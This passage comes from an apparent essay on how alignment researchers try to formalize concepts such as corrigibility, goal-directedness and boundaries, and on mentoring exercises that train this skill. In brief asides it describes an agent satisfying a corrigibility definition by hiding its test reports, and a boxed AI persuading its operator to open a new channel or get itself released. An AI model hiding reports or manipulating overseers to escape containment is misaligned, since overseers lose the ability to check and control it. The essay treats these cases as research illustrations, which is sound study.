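| 3. Don't cause a press | Fails after bad news | Yes, if tampering has a cost | Yes | Yes |
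| 4. Helpers obey too | No | Not addressed | Yes, if they inherit the objectives | With an extension |
| 5. Otherwise do the job | Yes, as if nobody will press | Only among runs of equal length | Yes, with approval for each action | Yes, until a request arrives |

The fourth requirement is the least well met. Hudson's extension penalizes actions that create agents without the same property, but it needs a list of those actions, and Hudson leaves open what counts as creating an agent. Training a neural network on an incorrigible goal presumably counts, but hiring a contractor who uses such a network is harder to classify.

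## What a failed or divided definition shows

If nobody can say whether hiring a contractor counts as "creating an agent", there are several possible reasons. The person attempting the definition may not know something that other people do. The word may cover several notions, each of them clear. The concept may be incoherent, so that nothing could have all the properties people expect of it. Or the concept may be sound, but the mathematics needed to define it may be missing or badly chosen. These problems feel much alike to the person who is stuck, so telling them apart takes further evidence.

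| Diagnosis | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Personal gap | Other people, working separately, write definitions that agree, and the person accepts theirs on seeing them |
| Several notions | Each definition works well for some purpose, and disputes end once people say which one they mean |
| Incoherent concept | A contradiction follows from assumptions that users of the concept refuse to give up |
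| Sound concept, wrong mathematics | People agree about cases or predict well without a definition, and different mathematical tools remove the failure |

More than one explanation can apply to the same failure. Gureckis's claim that information gain is never negative was a personal mistake, but an easy one to make because "information gain" can mean two things.

Speed at an instant was a sound concept before it had a rigorous definition. Speed is distance divided by time, and in an instant both are zero. In the late 1600s Newton and Leibniz calculated such speeds anyway, using quantities that they treated as zero at one step and not at the next. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley ridiculed these as "ghosts of departed quantities", and he was right that nobody could define them consistently. Mathematicians did not produce a rigorous definition, based on limits, until the nineteenth century.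 Every physicist in Europe in 1734 would have failed a test of understanding that required a formal definition, although their calculations predicted the motions of the planets very well. At the time, those predictions were the best evidence that the concept was worth keeping.

Mathematicians around 1900 were comfortable with the idea that every property defines a set. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it didn't. This contradiction follows from the idea with almost no other assumptions, so better notation couldn't have fixed it. Mathematicians gave up the idea but kept the word "set".

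### Computability and fairness

Informally, a function is computable if someone could work out its values by following fixed rules, with no ingenuity. An early candidate definition covered only the functions built from simple ones using loops whose length is known before they start. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that anyone can calculate by rule but that grows faster than any of these, which showed that the definition was too narrow but gave no reason to abandon the informal concept.

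During the 1930s, Alonzo Church started from a notation for functions, Kurt Gödel from systems of equations, and Alan Turing from a clerk who reads and writes one symbol at a time on squared paper. By 1937, Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that the three resulting definitions of computability cover the same functions.

The agreement is impressive because the three definitions had such different starting points, but they could still share a mistake. Gödel found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory and was persuaded only after Turing analysed what a clerk can do in a single step. Kleene tried to refute the proposal with a standard method. He would list every function in the class, then define a new one that differs from the first at 1, from the second at 2, and so on, so that it can't be on the list. Applied to the older, narrower definition, this method produces a computable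 function that the definition misses. It fails against Church's definition because some of the listed calculations never finish and no rule identifies all of them, so nobody can compute the new function. Kleene later recalled becoming a supporter overnight.

In 2016, ProPublica examined a score that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The score's developer answered that a given score meant roughly the same risk in either group. Both sides had a clear idea of fairness, but that same year Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that ideas like these conflict.

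They considered three requirements. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, 60% of the people who score 0.6 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who won't reoffend have the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who will reoffend do too. The invented scores below are calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
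| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Score 0.6 | 80, of whom 48 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Score 0.1 | 20, of whom 2 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| Average score of those who don't reoffend | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Average score of those who do | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Different numbers wouldn't help. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *x* the average score of those who don't, and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's overall average equal to *p*, so

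*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p* × (1 − *y* + *x*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, this can hold for both only if 1 − *y* + *x* is zero. Then *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the scores predict perfectly. If they don't, the two groups must reoffend at the same rate.

Each requirement is clear on its own, and each addresses a different person's question. A judge wants to know what a score of 0.6 means. A defendant who won't reoffend wants to know whether belonging to group A puts them at a disadvantage. This supports the view that "fair" covers several notions. But someone who insists that a fair score must meet all three requirements has an incoherent concept, at least for groups that differ and predictions that sometimes err. The theorem holds in both cases, so the diagnosis depends on whether people are willing to give up a requirement.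 Thornley's theorems about shutdown leave a similar choice.

So far, attempts to define alignment concepts have more often split a concept into several than converged on one definition. This is only weak evidence about how they will end up, since the only definition of computability known in 1930 was one that failed, and working definitions came later.

### Whether a concept needs one definition

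In 1950, Rudolf Carnap set out how to replace a vague concept with an exact one. He called the replacement an explication, and he would have judged each definition by four criteria rather than asking which was correct. An explication should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most uses, and it should have exact rules. It should also be fruitful, meaning that it figures in many general laws or theorems, and as simple as the other three criteria allow. For example, people once called anything that lived in water a fish, including whales. The zoologists' narrower concept departs from that usage, but a far greater number of general statements are true of the animals it covers.

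By this standard, a tree doesn't refute Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Excluding trees is a drawback, like excluding whales, to weigh against what the definition lets people prove. This standard is sensible for someone building a theory, but it weakens formalization as a test, because a fruitful replacement needn't show that anyone understood the old concept. The philosopher P. F. Strawson similarly complained that an exact substitute for an everyday idea doesn't help someone who is puzzled by the idea itself.

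Ludwig Wittgenstein's objection goes further. He looked for something that all games have in common and found only overlapping similarities, like those among the members of a family. Many games have winners, but a child throwing a ball at a wall doesn't win anything. Some games need skill and others only luck. People still use the word "game" without trouble. If corrigibility is like this, failing to find a single definition of it doesn't show a gap in anybody's understanding.

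A family-resemblance concept can still be formalized. "Has at least three of these five features" is an exact definition, even if the number three is arbitrary. Games may not be a good example of such a concept, since Bernard Suits proposed in 1978 that playing a game is, roughly, voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Family resemblance is a plausible diagnosis when people confidently agree about the cases but also accept exceptions to every proposed common feature. It explains much less when they disagree about the cases, as they do about whether a thermostat optimizes. Even a good concept of this kind is risky in an argument, because a result proved for some members of the family may be false for others.

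### Formalizing too early

Shimi and a reader disagreed in 2021 about how much a failed formalization shows. The reader thought that someone who was truly no longer confused about an idea should need little further effort to formalize it, so failing to do so was a warning sign. The reader's examples of success were Turner's work on power, Wentworth's on abstraction, and Garrabrant's on dividing an agent from its environment. Shimi answered that, of these, only the work on abstraction had a reputation for completely clarifying its concept, and that many of the field's most valuable ideas, such as deception and the orthogonality thesis (that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal), had no formal version. Shimi thought that how exact an idea has to be depends on its use. Deception has to be formalized before it can be put into a program, but not for someone to notice that a safety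 plan fails if the AI lies.

The reader then narrowed the claim, arguing that writing a program with some property may be useless as engineering but still test whether one understands the property as well as one thinks, so some formal work that looks premature is worth doing. Shimi agreed with almost all of this, and granted that one should be able to write a fully clarified concept down as a model or a program. They still disagreed about how much a partly clarified concept is worth. Shimi seems right that it can be worth a lot. The phrase "little further effort" is also doubtful when the necessary mathematics doesn't exist yet, as it once didn't for speed at an instant.

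In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Shimi draws on a background in theoretical computer science to describe two ways mathematics can mislead researchers. One is haste. A researcher tired of muddy discussions writes an ad hoc formula, feels relieved to be doing real mathematics again, and then studies the formula instead of the idea. Shimi admits doing this with goal-directedness until Wentworth pointed it out.

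Another mistake is to judge a formal definition by mathematicians' standards, which favour sophisticated tools, elegance and generality. Shimi finds that clarifying an idea usually takes only basic objects, such as graphs and probability distributions. (One of Kosoy's theories, which uses functional analysis, may be an exception.) Sophisticated tools can still help later to work out what a simple definition implies. A clumsy model that keeps a crucial detail is better than an elegant one that loses it, and there is little point in finding the most general space in which a definition works if only ordinary space will ever come up. Newcomers who adopt these standards may also think they need far more mathematics than they do.

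Most of Shimi's remedies make a formula easier to give up. One is to treat certainty about the formula as a reason for suspicion, imagine that it has already turned out to be wrong, and look for where it fails. Shimi tried this on a formula for goal-directedness by searching for cases where a goal and its opposite came out almost equal, the same weakness that the 25% agent exposes in the entropy measure. Another remedy, which Shimi learned from Garrabrant, is to put off formalizing an idea and leave it vague until it takes shape, using lists of positive and negative examples in the meantime. Shimi also recommends building several toy models, contradictory ones if possible. A second model that conflicts with the first makes it harder to simply adopt the first, and shows where two intuitions conflict.

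Wentworth advises formalizing an idea for one use at a time and then unifying the results. Each use makes certain requirements easy to see, which can then be checked against the other uses. Wentworth doesn't generally expect a good result from fewer than three uses, and compares the method to locating a point on a map by triangulation. The uses should differ as much as possible while still seeming to involve the same idea. For corrigibility, they might be stopping a job, replacing a goal, and shutting down a helper the agent has built.

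This rule also helps show whether a concept covers more than one notion. Computability passed this test without anyone planning it, since the notation, the equations and the clerk were three very different starting points that led to one class of functions. The judge's question and the defendant's lead to different definitions of fairness, which suggests that there were at least two notions. Agreement across three similar uses would prove little, just as a family without half-siblings can't separate the two definitions of "sibling".

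Shimi means these warnings for people who use formulas too readily, but advises researchers from philosophy and the social sciences (other than economics) to build more mathematical models. Their suspicion of formalization already protects them from some of the mistakes.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Success is also weak evidence of understanding, even when it comes with computer-checked theorems. Lean can certify that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended idea. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and any *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and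 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nobody could prove that version, so trying to prove it would expose the mistake. But if a statement is true and fails to capture the intended concept, proving it won't reveal the problem. For example, a checked proof that Agent C is shutdown instructable would be valid, even though Agent C's operator would never see a test report.

A formal statement can also cover less than its paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. By Xena's count, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers sets out to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean hasn't checked the conjecture.

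Even reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions its statement depends on fill about 5,600 lines, and Xena reports no known person who claims to have carefully checked the hardest ones. By far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A successful proof is therefore stronger evidence for the definitions when the theorem is demanding and mathematicians already know what the answer should be. A new definition of goal-directedness usually has neither a demanding theorem nor a known answer to test it against.

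A problem stated in ordinary prose can also miss the intended idea. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that attempted 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, all listed as open in a public database. Mathematicians gave 200 of its answers a definite grade. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those solved the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading, often a trivial one. In one case, the database had accurately copied a problem that Erdős himself had misstated in a paper.

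However, an unintended solution can be informative. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), AI first solved one version of a vaguely worded problem. Participants in an online forum then identified the version they took to be the intended one, and AI also solved that.

*Formal Conjectures* uses easy solutions in a similar way. Its maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, and the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly reveal faulty statements. Of the 291 such faults they have fixed, 252 (87%) were mistakes in translating accurate prose, which are much like personal gaps. In another 23, the prose left out something that experts take for granted, and in the remaining 16 the prose itself was wrong. Alignment researchers shouldn't expect a similar share of translation mistakes, because they rarely have an accurate informal statement to translate.

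In the best-known case of 2026, the formal statement matched the official written problem, but many experts still felt that the proof had settled the wrong question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether the flow can become infinitely fast at some point ("blow up"). In September, OpenAI proved that it can if a suitable external force acts on the fluid. The official problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows such a force as one option. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean version of this problem, and OpenAI's checked proof uses it with only technical changes.

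The official text of the Clay Navier-Stokes problem had allowed an external force for 26 years. But Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without an external force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the Clay problem settled but the most important problem unsolved.

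A checked proof may differ from the argument it came from. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They also found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work, including an estimate that needs bounds on four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the code.

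The theorems are true either way, but the silent repair is a problem for anyone using formalization to test their own understanding. A researcher who gives a chatbot a vague account of corrigibility may get back an exact definition with every gap filled, and never find out where the gaps were.

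## Formalization exercises in mentoring

Some mentors have set exercises in which learners must find the gaps in a concept themselves. The best documented are those John Wentworth ran in 2022 for SERI MATS (now MATS), a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. In the central exercise, a partner asks the learner questions throughout but may not supply the answers.

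Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022) describes his summer group's three weeks of training. A later group met online for six weeks, usually four days a week for about an hour a day, and one participant wrote up each day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*.

### The conjecture workshop

This exercise takes two people about an hour. One of them, the conjecturer, starts with an intuitive argument and tries to turn it into a conjecture, a statement exact enough to prove or disprove. The other, the facilitator, helps the conjecturer express the idea. They don't try to settle whether the conjecture is true. But if it looks trivially true or false once it is formal, it probably leaves out some important part of the intuition.

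*MATS Models* suggests five loose steps and uses a party as the example.

| Step | Example | What the facilitator keeps asking |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a concrete story | A host wants ten people, who could all be doing different things, in one room on one night | What is that, physically? |
| Make a concrete claim | All ten invitations must give the same time and place | What is that, physically? |
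| Make the claim general | To steer part of the world into a small set of states, a system's actions must "point in the same direction" | Can you say that again slowly? What shall we call this thing, and what type of thing is it? |
| Make it formal | Many of the host's actions must rank near the top by E[log P′(X)] | What can vary in the story but not in the formula, or the reverse? |
| Wiggle | Change one detail of the party at a time | Does the formula allow the same changes as the story? |

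In the formula, X is how the evening turns out and P′ is a probability distribution over evenings on which the party succeeds. Whenever something is vague, the pair goes back to the first step. The last step uses a technique from school geometry, where students can imagine a diagram wiggling to see which parts are free to move.

Wentworth offers the formula only as a sketch, but varying it shows the purpose of the last step. Suppose each guest has a 5% chance of falling ill. If an evening with a guest missing doesn't count as a success, P′ gives it a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any chance of failure then makes the average minus infinity, so ten matching invitations score no better than none.

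One repair is to give each failed evening a small probability under P′. For example, P′ could assign 1/2 to the party and 1/1,024 to each of 512 ways for it to fail. With logarithms to base 2, a party then scores −1 and a failure −10. Matching invitations bring all ten guests with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so their expected score is about −4.6, compared with −10 for sending no invitations.

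Another change to the example exposes a vaguer part of the definition. If the host moves all ten invitations from Friday to Saturday, the party still works, but if the host moves only five, it doesn't. Yet if we score each invitation before settling the other nine, Friday and Saturday are equally good for every guest, so five of each would pass. The formula has to specify what the host knows about the other invitations when choosing each one, which "point in the same direction" leaves out.

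### Why the facilitator doesn't steer

Facilitators may not suggest strategies, solutions, failure modes or any other ideas of their own. Wentworth credits Nate Soares with the claim that at most two people can work together to turn a vague idea into a rigorous argument, and that the second has to be a facilitator. (The wording is Wentworth's, and he hadn't checked it with Soares.) The reason is that a suggestion can easily replace a vague idea with a different one.

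Suppose the conjecturer is struggling to say why the invitations have to match, and the facilitator says, "So it's a coordination game?" A coordination game has several players who each choose for themselves, but the party has only one planner. Game theorists already have a theory of such games, so the pair might spend the rest of the hour on a good formalization of something the conjecturer never had in mind.

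The rule matters even more if the exercise is meant to test understanding, because once a facilitator supplies a missing assumption, nobody can find out whether the conjecturer had it in mind.

Facilitators can also do too little. Wentworth found that "approximately 100% of people are not annoying enough" in this role, and advises them to interrupt and keep demanding examples. They can practice this in another exercise, in which one person reads the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and, after every sentence, makes up a concrete example of what it might be about. The partner's job is to complain that the example isn't concrete enough.

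*Problem Solving With a Generator and Refuter* recommends a different pairing, in which one person proposes ideas and the other shows why they don't work. It concentrates on conjectures that are already concrete, such as whether a multiplication algorithm that uses very little memory exists. Quick refutations save time at that stage, and there is less risk of losing an idea because it is still vague.

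Someone formalizing a concept probably needs both kinds of partner, first the facilitator and then the one who refutes. A facilitator who isn't allowed to mention failure modes can't bring up the best separating examples. Harms found the worst fault in the corrigibility formula only because a reader asked for a toy problem. But a partner who starts refuting before there is a formula will likely refute a version of the idea that the conjecturer doesn't hold.

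### Ten minutes to define a boundary

The later group's theory week began with a concept that had no agreed definition. Participants first read an essay by Andrew Critch, who argues that utility theory lacks the concept of a boundary. Roughly, a boundary is whatever separates an agent from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell. According to the participant's account, the session then went like this:

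1. In groups of two or three, write a mathematical definition of a boundary. It should be precise, assume as little as possible, and have the properties that Critch wants the concept for. This takes about ten minutes.
2. Spend about five minutes comparing the groups' definitions.
3. Choose one definition for everyone to work on, and make it more precise or find outright mistakes in it.
4. Define power, or control, mathematically.
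5. Work out what the definition of a boundary implies about "boxed" AI, which affects the world only through specified channels and doesn't try to gain others.
6. Ask what will go wrong for someone who relies heavily on the definition.

Power came up because the participants' idea of a boundary turned out to depend on it. For example, a group might define a boundary as a set of variables such that, once you know them, learning about the inside doesn't help you predict the outside. For a house, these variables would describe everything that passes through the doors and windows. But burglars use doors and windows too, so a burglary leaves this boundary intact. To distinguish a burglar from a guest, the group would have to consider who controls the door.

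The sixth task would expose a related fault. If an engineer used this definition to contain a boxed AI, the AI could persuade its operator to open a second channel using only the existing one. None of the participants thought they had found a "True Name" for boundaries, Wentworth's term for a definition that still holds when a powerful system optimizes against it.

The participant called the session very useful and fun. They hadn't thought of trying such a thing before, but found it quite manageable to come up with interesting ideas. (It can also feel manageable to people who haven't noticed the difficulty yet, so this doesn't show how good the definitions were.)

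The next day, pairs spent ten minutes on each of several concepts, looking for things they had never thought of as examples of it. In the summer version, the concepts included optimization and agents. Wentworth reasons that unfamiliar examples lead people to border cases, where they notice which parts of the idea matter. The exercise is also a quick way to collect separating examples before anyone is attached to a formula.

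### Definitions without a claim

Theory week ended with a conjecture workshop that went badly. The participant found it exciting but couldn't quickly think of a suitable conjecture, and worked on a statement that didn't really make sense. In a comment on the account, Wentworth wrote that many of the exercises had needed more time, but that this was the only workshop with a more basic flaw in its implementation.

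A conjecture needs some properties that it assumes and others that follow from them. Many people in this group turned an intuitive concept into a definition and stopped there. Wentworth had previously run the workshop with people who were selected differently and needed other kinds of help. In hindsight, he thought this group should have heard much more about the properties that follow from the assumed ones.

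In the house example, the definition supplies the assumption, which implies that the inside and the outside can't share more information than the boundary variables carry. So if a boxed AI may only answer a single yes-or-no question, it can share at most 1 bit with the outside world. This is easy to prove but less reassuring than it sounds, because 1 bit is enough to get the AI released if the question was whether to let it out. A group that stops at the definition has no such result to compare with what it wanted boundaries to do.

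### Programming without a time limit

In a coding exercise from the first week of the course, participants imagine a USB stick containing a "hypercomputer", which runs any program and returns the output within microseconds, however many steps the program takes. They choose an alignment task and start writing a program for it. One task is to find out whether a neural network contains a learned optimizer and, if so, what the optimizer's objective is. Another is to take a physical description of a bacterium and return any goals it implies. Participants can use pseudocode, and a function can even be a note about what it should do, provided they think about its inputs and outputs.

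With unlimited computation, nobody can blame a failure on slow hardware. For the bacterium, someone might get this far:

```
def find_goal(bacterium):
    behaviour = simulate(bacterium, all_situations)
    candidates = all_utility_functions(max_length)
    return max(candidates, key=lambda U: score(U, behaviour))

def score(U, behaviour):
    # TODO: how good is U as an account of the bacterium's goal?
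```

Simulating the bacterium and listing the utility functions would take far too long on a real computer, but a programmer could write the code for both. Nobody can write `score` without first deciding what makes a utility function the bacterium's goal. If `score` measures only how well the bacterium maximizes U, the highest-scoring function may be Shah's, which gives a point for whatever the bacterium does anyway. To define `all_situations`, somebody also has to decide which surroundings count.

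The participant thought the exercise was only "ok" at their stage. They had no concrete idea of how to begin, so they never got far enough to run into an obstacle. Wentworth had advised choosing a task that seemed neither the most nor the least confusing, but that still requires knowing enough to start. When a beginner can't write anything, the failure doesn't point to any particular gap.

### Problems by Hebbar and Ngo

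In 2022 Vivek Hebbar, another SERI MATS mentor, set an exercise similar to the hypercomputer one. The applicant has unlimited computation and may replace human values with a much simpler goal, maximizing the amount of diamond in the universe. They have to describe a scheme that would produce an AI with this goal, ideally with detailed pseudocode, since a description in words often hides how hard a component is to specify. Then they imagine that the scheme has failed and explain how.

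The diamond is a clever choice because it removes ethics from the problem. Other questions remain, such as how to make a program that receives camera images pursue diamond rather than pictures of diamond.

Hebbar used the problems to select people to work with him and Soares. SERI MATS (2022) required applicants to answer such questions in writing and warned that they could be hard. Hebbar's applicants had to attempt either the diamond problem or a detailed critique of an alignment proposal. They were also asked to submit every difficulty they noticed and every failed idea, even if they found no promising scheme. This makes the answers much more useful as a test, because a reader can see where each attempt failed.

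Richard Ngo's list, also from 2022, is broader. It contains a few dozen exercises, rated from one to three stars for difficulty, on subjects from neural networks to evolution. In one, the reader thinks of a bias in human decisions, describes a case where it leads someone to choose wrongly, and formulates an algorithm that would still infer what the person really wanted. In others, the reader identifies the assumptions behind an existing formalization. Ngo hadn't solved all the exercises and warned that the ratings might be quite inaccurate.

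Many of Ngo's exercises link to answers, so readers can compare them with their own, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants could. Hebbar's applicants had only the instruction to imagine their scheme failing. But anyone working through Ngo's list can skip the parts that would embarrass them, since nobody is waiting for their answers. A member of Hebbar's team who had helped with the problems said that most people couldn't choose between the two sets without knowing more about what made each one good. Nobody seems to have published a comparison since.

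### What theory programmes set now

Theory programmes in 2025 and 2026 have mostly set whole projects instead of short exercises. For the theory track of its ten-week autumn 2026 programme, MATS wanted people who would stay with problems where "the right formalization is itself part of the work". Abram Demski, one of the mentors, estimates an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Someone with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce or check proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. Demski and each fellow aim to settle on a topic by the second week.

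Ngo, who also mentors at MATS, leaves the choice more open. His only constraint, according to MATS's *Richard Ngo*, is that fellows aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. One recent project modelled a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests.

Dovetail, a research group on the foundations of agency, describes almost all its ideas as "pre-mathematical" in its call for fellows (Dovetail, 2025), meaning that the first job is to translate them into a suitable formalism. One suggested project was to formalize the fragility of value, the idea that an AI with slightly wrong values could destroy most of what people care about. Other projects started from an existing theorem. Applicants who pass two interviews receive £200 to spend 6 to 10 hours on a project proposal, which is a small sample of the real work.

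By the call's estimate, newcomers to such projects need about six of the ten weeks to get up to speed. After an earlier fellowship, Dovetail's Alex Altair estimated that this takes about three months, the full length of that fellowship. Its four fellows produced two posts with small original results.

Altair also encourages fellows to write explainers of existing research, since this will "crisply show the bounds of your understanding". Researchers hope for the same benefit from formalization, but an explainer is a safer exercise for a beginner because its subject already has an exact definition that the writer can check their work against.

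Iliad's month-long course is more like a university course. Its April 2026 materials include mathematical exercises with solutions, mostly about existing formalisms. In one module, participants study which assumptions about preferences allow a utility function to represent them, and what changes if they drop some of those assumptions. This would be good preparation for reading Thornley's theorems, and it shows participants what a finished formalization looks like. But they don't have to decide what to formalize, which is where most of the trouble with corrigibility and goal-directedness began. A graduate course at the Fields Academy in Toronto, which recommends Iliad's materials, spends a week on agency, goal-directed behaviour and corrigibility, and grades students on a final project.

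Ready-made exercises can also teach a disputed inference. Iliad's text says that an agent that reliably avoids exploitation through trades must behave as if it had a consistent utility function. A commenter who had published a critique of that argument was surprised that the text did not reference the critique.

The organizers of AFFINE, a 2026 seminar for thirty people at a Bohemian chateau, object to asking for results at all. *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) argues that people in an unsettled field can produce presentable work quickly and predictably only by accepting a frame too early. According to one participant, the organizers called a mandatory meeting halfway through the seminar and told everybody to stop, because they were far too focused on visible output. Participants learned mostly from each other, using an app to offer explanations of particular topics and meeting at whiteboards.

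This is close to Shimi's warning about haste. People can easily throw away a boundary definition that took ten minutes, so the danger is greater in a ten-week fellowship that has to end with a paper or report. A fellow who discovers in week eight that the definition was wrong has a strong incentive to keep it. One drawback of the whiteboards is that participants kept wiping and refilling them, so nobody could later check what someone had claimed to understand.

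### When an AI model writes the definition

Learners can now skip any of these exercises by asking an AI model for a definition. The model's definition may well be better than any they would have written, but the exercise then tests the model instead of their own understanding of the concept.

AFFINE's organizers add that it is very hard to judge intellectual work that you couldn't do yourself. They also think that models are much better at well-specified problems than at questions with no settled frame. For example, a learner might ask a model what a boundary is and get back the definition about inside and outside variables, with a proof of the 1-bit limit, all of it correct. To notice the burglar case, the learner would have to ask what boundaries are for, as the theory-week exercise made people do.

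Pixton (2026) gives a more favourable account. The mathematician Aaron Pixton thinks that in 2026 some uses of language models became a net benefit to Pixton's own mathematical understanding, though still a fairly small one. The most straightforward use was having a model write code for examples too messy to work out by hand.

That division of labour would suit formalization exercises. The learner could write the definition and have a model apply it to a hundred cases, including some the learner would never have thought of. A model could also act as the facilitator, instructed to ask for examples and types but never to propose anything. Or it could supply a draft for learners to repair after they had finished their own. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these arrangements helps people learn to define concepts, or how much they lose by starting from a model's draft.

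Programmes that select people by written answers have a related problem with AI-written text. An unsigned MATS (2026) analysis found that applicants did worse if a detector rated more of their text as AI-written, and recommended a more explicit policy on AI use.

### How good the evidence is

Nearly all the evidence that these exercises work is testimony from participants and mentors. Wentworth reported that people found the workshops valuable even after doing them once, but he didn't know how often anyone should repeat them, "or even whether the workshops install the skills in a lasting way at all".

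Thomas Larsen, who took part in Wentworth's summer group, gives one of the strongest endorsements. In a testimonial on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Larsen estimates having learned more than three times as fast as if Larsen had spent the time alone, studying a branch of alignment mathematics. The estimate covers the whole programme, including the company of other researchers, and Larsen later took part in a second cohort, with Soares. Even if the estimate is right, we can't tell how much of the gain came from any one exercise.

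About a month after the AFFINE seminar ended, participants rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. The organizers write that the numbers don't matter and that they can't measure what they were really aiming for. Altair received almost entirely positive anonymous feedback but doesn't put much weight on such signs, having seen others repeatedly attract funding and followers without using either well.

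Such ratings show that people like the exercises, which a mentor needs to know. But the exercises are meant to correct people's misjudgements of their own understanding, and a good one might lead people to rate their understanding lower than before. It would therefore be odd to measure the exercises' success by asking people how much they now understand.

Mentors' ratings wouldn't reliably show whether a fellow has become better at defining concepts. In the MATS analysis, which draws on five cohorts, mentors' ratings of fellows on four qualities mostly rise and fall together, and a single overall factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation. If a fellow became much better at defining concepts and at nothing else, the ratings might hardly change. According to the analysis, the programme's alumni survey is also limited because it is voluntary and attracts the more successful alumni.

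Its findings on selection are a reason for caution in using hard problems to choose fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted whom mentors admitted but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated those people. Mentors rate only the people they admitted, which weakens any such relation. Nobody seems to have published a similar check on problems like Hebbar's.

### A fair trial

An experimenter could test whether trying to define a concept reveals gaps in a person's understanding of it, and separately whether practice at defining concepts makes people better at later research.

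A test of the first claim could have each participant work on two concepts, such as corrigibility and optimization. They would spend an hour formalizing one with a facilitator and an hour discussing the other with the same person in ordinary language, with a coin toss deciding which concept they formalize. Afterwards they would look for faults in prepared definitions of both concepts, such as a definition of corrigibility that an agent can satisfy by hiding its test reports. Graders who didn't know which concept each participant had formalized would count the faults the participants found.

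Participants would also predict their own scores, which would show whether the hour had made them better judges of their understanding or merely less confident. They should also predict their score on a third concept that they hadn't worked on. If confidence fell equally for all three concepts, the exercise would have produced only the general drop in confidence that psychologists found in the studies of zippers and snow.

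Testing the second claim requires separate groups and more time. Half of a cohort would do the workshops, while the other half would spend the same hours with the same mentors on a plausible alternative, such as writing explainers. Six months later, everyone would formalize a concept they had never worked on, and graders would check whether each definition handles unfamiliar cases and whether any claim follows from it. The experimenters should also record who completed the exercise as intended, since many people in Wentworth's later group never got as far as a claim.

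Small cohorts would make this difficult. With 15 people in each half, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for a few hours of teaching. Detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations with the same probability takes about 64 people in each half. Wentworth's summer group had around 15 people altogether, so several programmes would have to agree on a common test and pool their results.

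## A supervised attempt to formalize goal-directedness

Nobody has published a trial like this, but the mathematician Morgan Rogers did write down what they expected before trying to define goal-directedness. Rogers worked on the project in 2022 under Adam Shimi's supervision and published five posts about it between January and August. These posts may be the only long public record of a supervised attempt of this kind.

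The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI, paid for the project. It had previously given Shimi $60,000 to move into alignment research. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), the grant's evaluator particularly praised Shimi's review of earlier writing on goal-directedness.

### Beliefs written down in advance

Rogers wrote the opening post, *Goal-directedness* (January 2022), before the work began, partly to see how the beliefs stated in it would change. Rogers initially thought that an agent is goal-directed to the extent that its goals explain its behaviour more simply than a mechanical description does.

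Rogers expected goal-directedness to be a matter of degree. For very simple systems the distinction should disappear, because saying that a ball "wants" to accelerate towards the ground is about as simple as describing its fall. Shah's twitching robot should therefore cause no problems. Rogers also hoped for a definition that gives a numerical score in at least one standard model, such as a Markov decision process. The score should be roughly continuous, so that small changes in the behaviour, the environment or the available information don't change it much.

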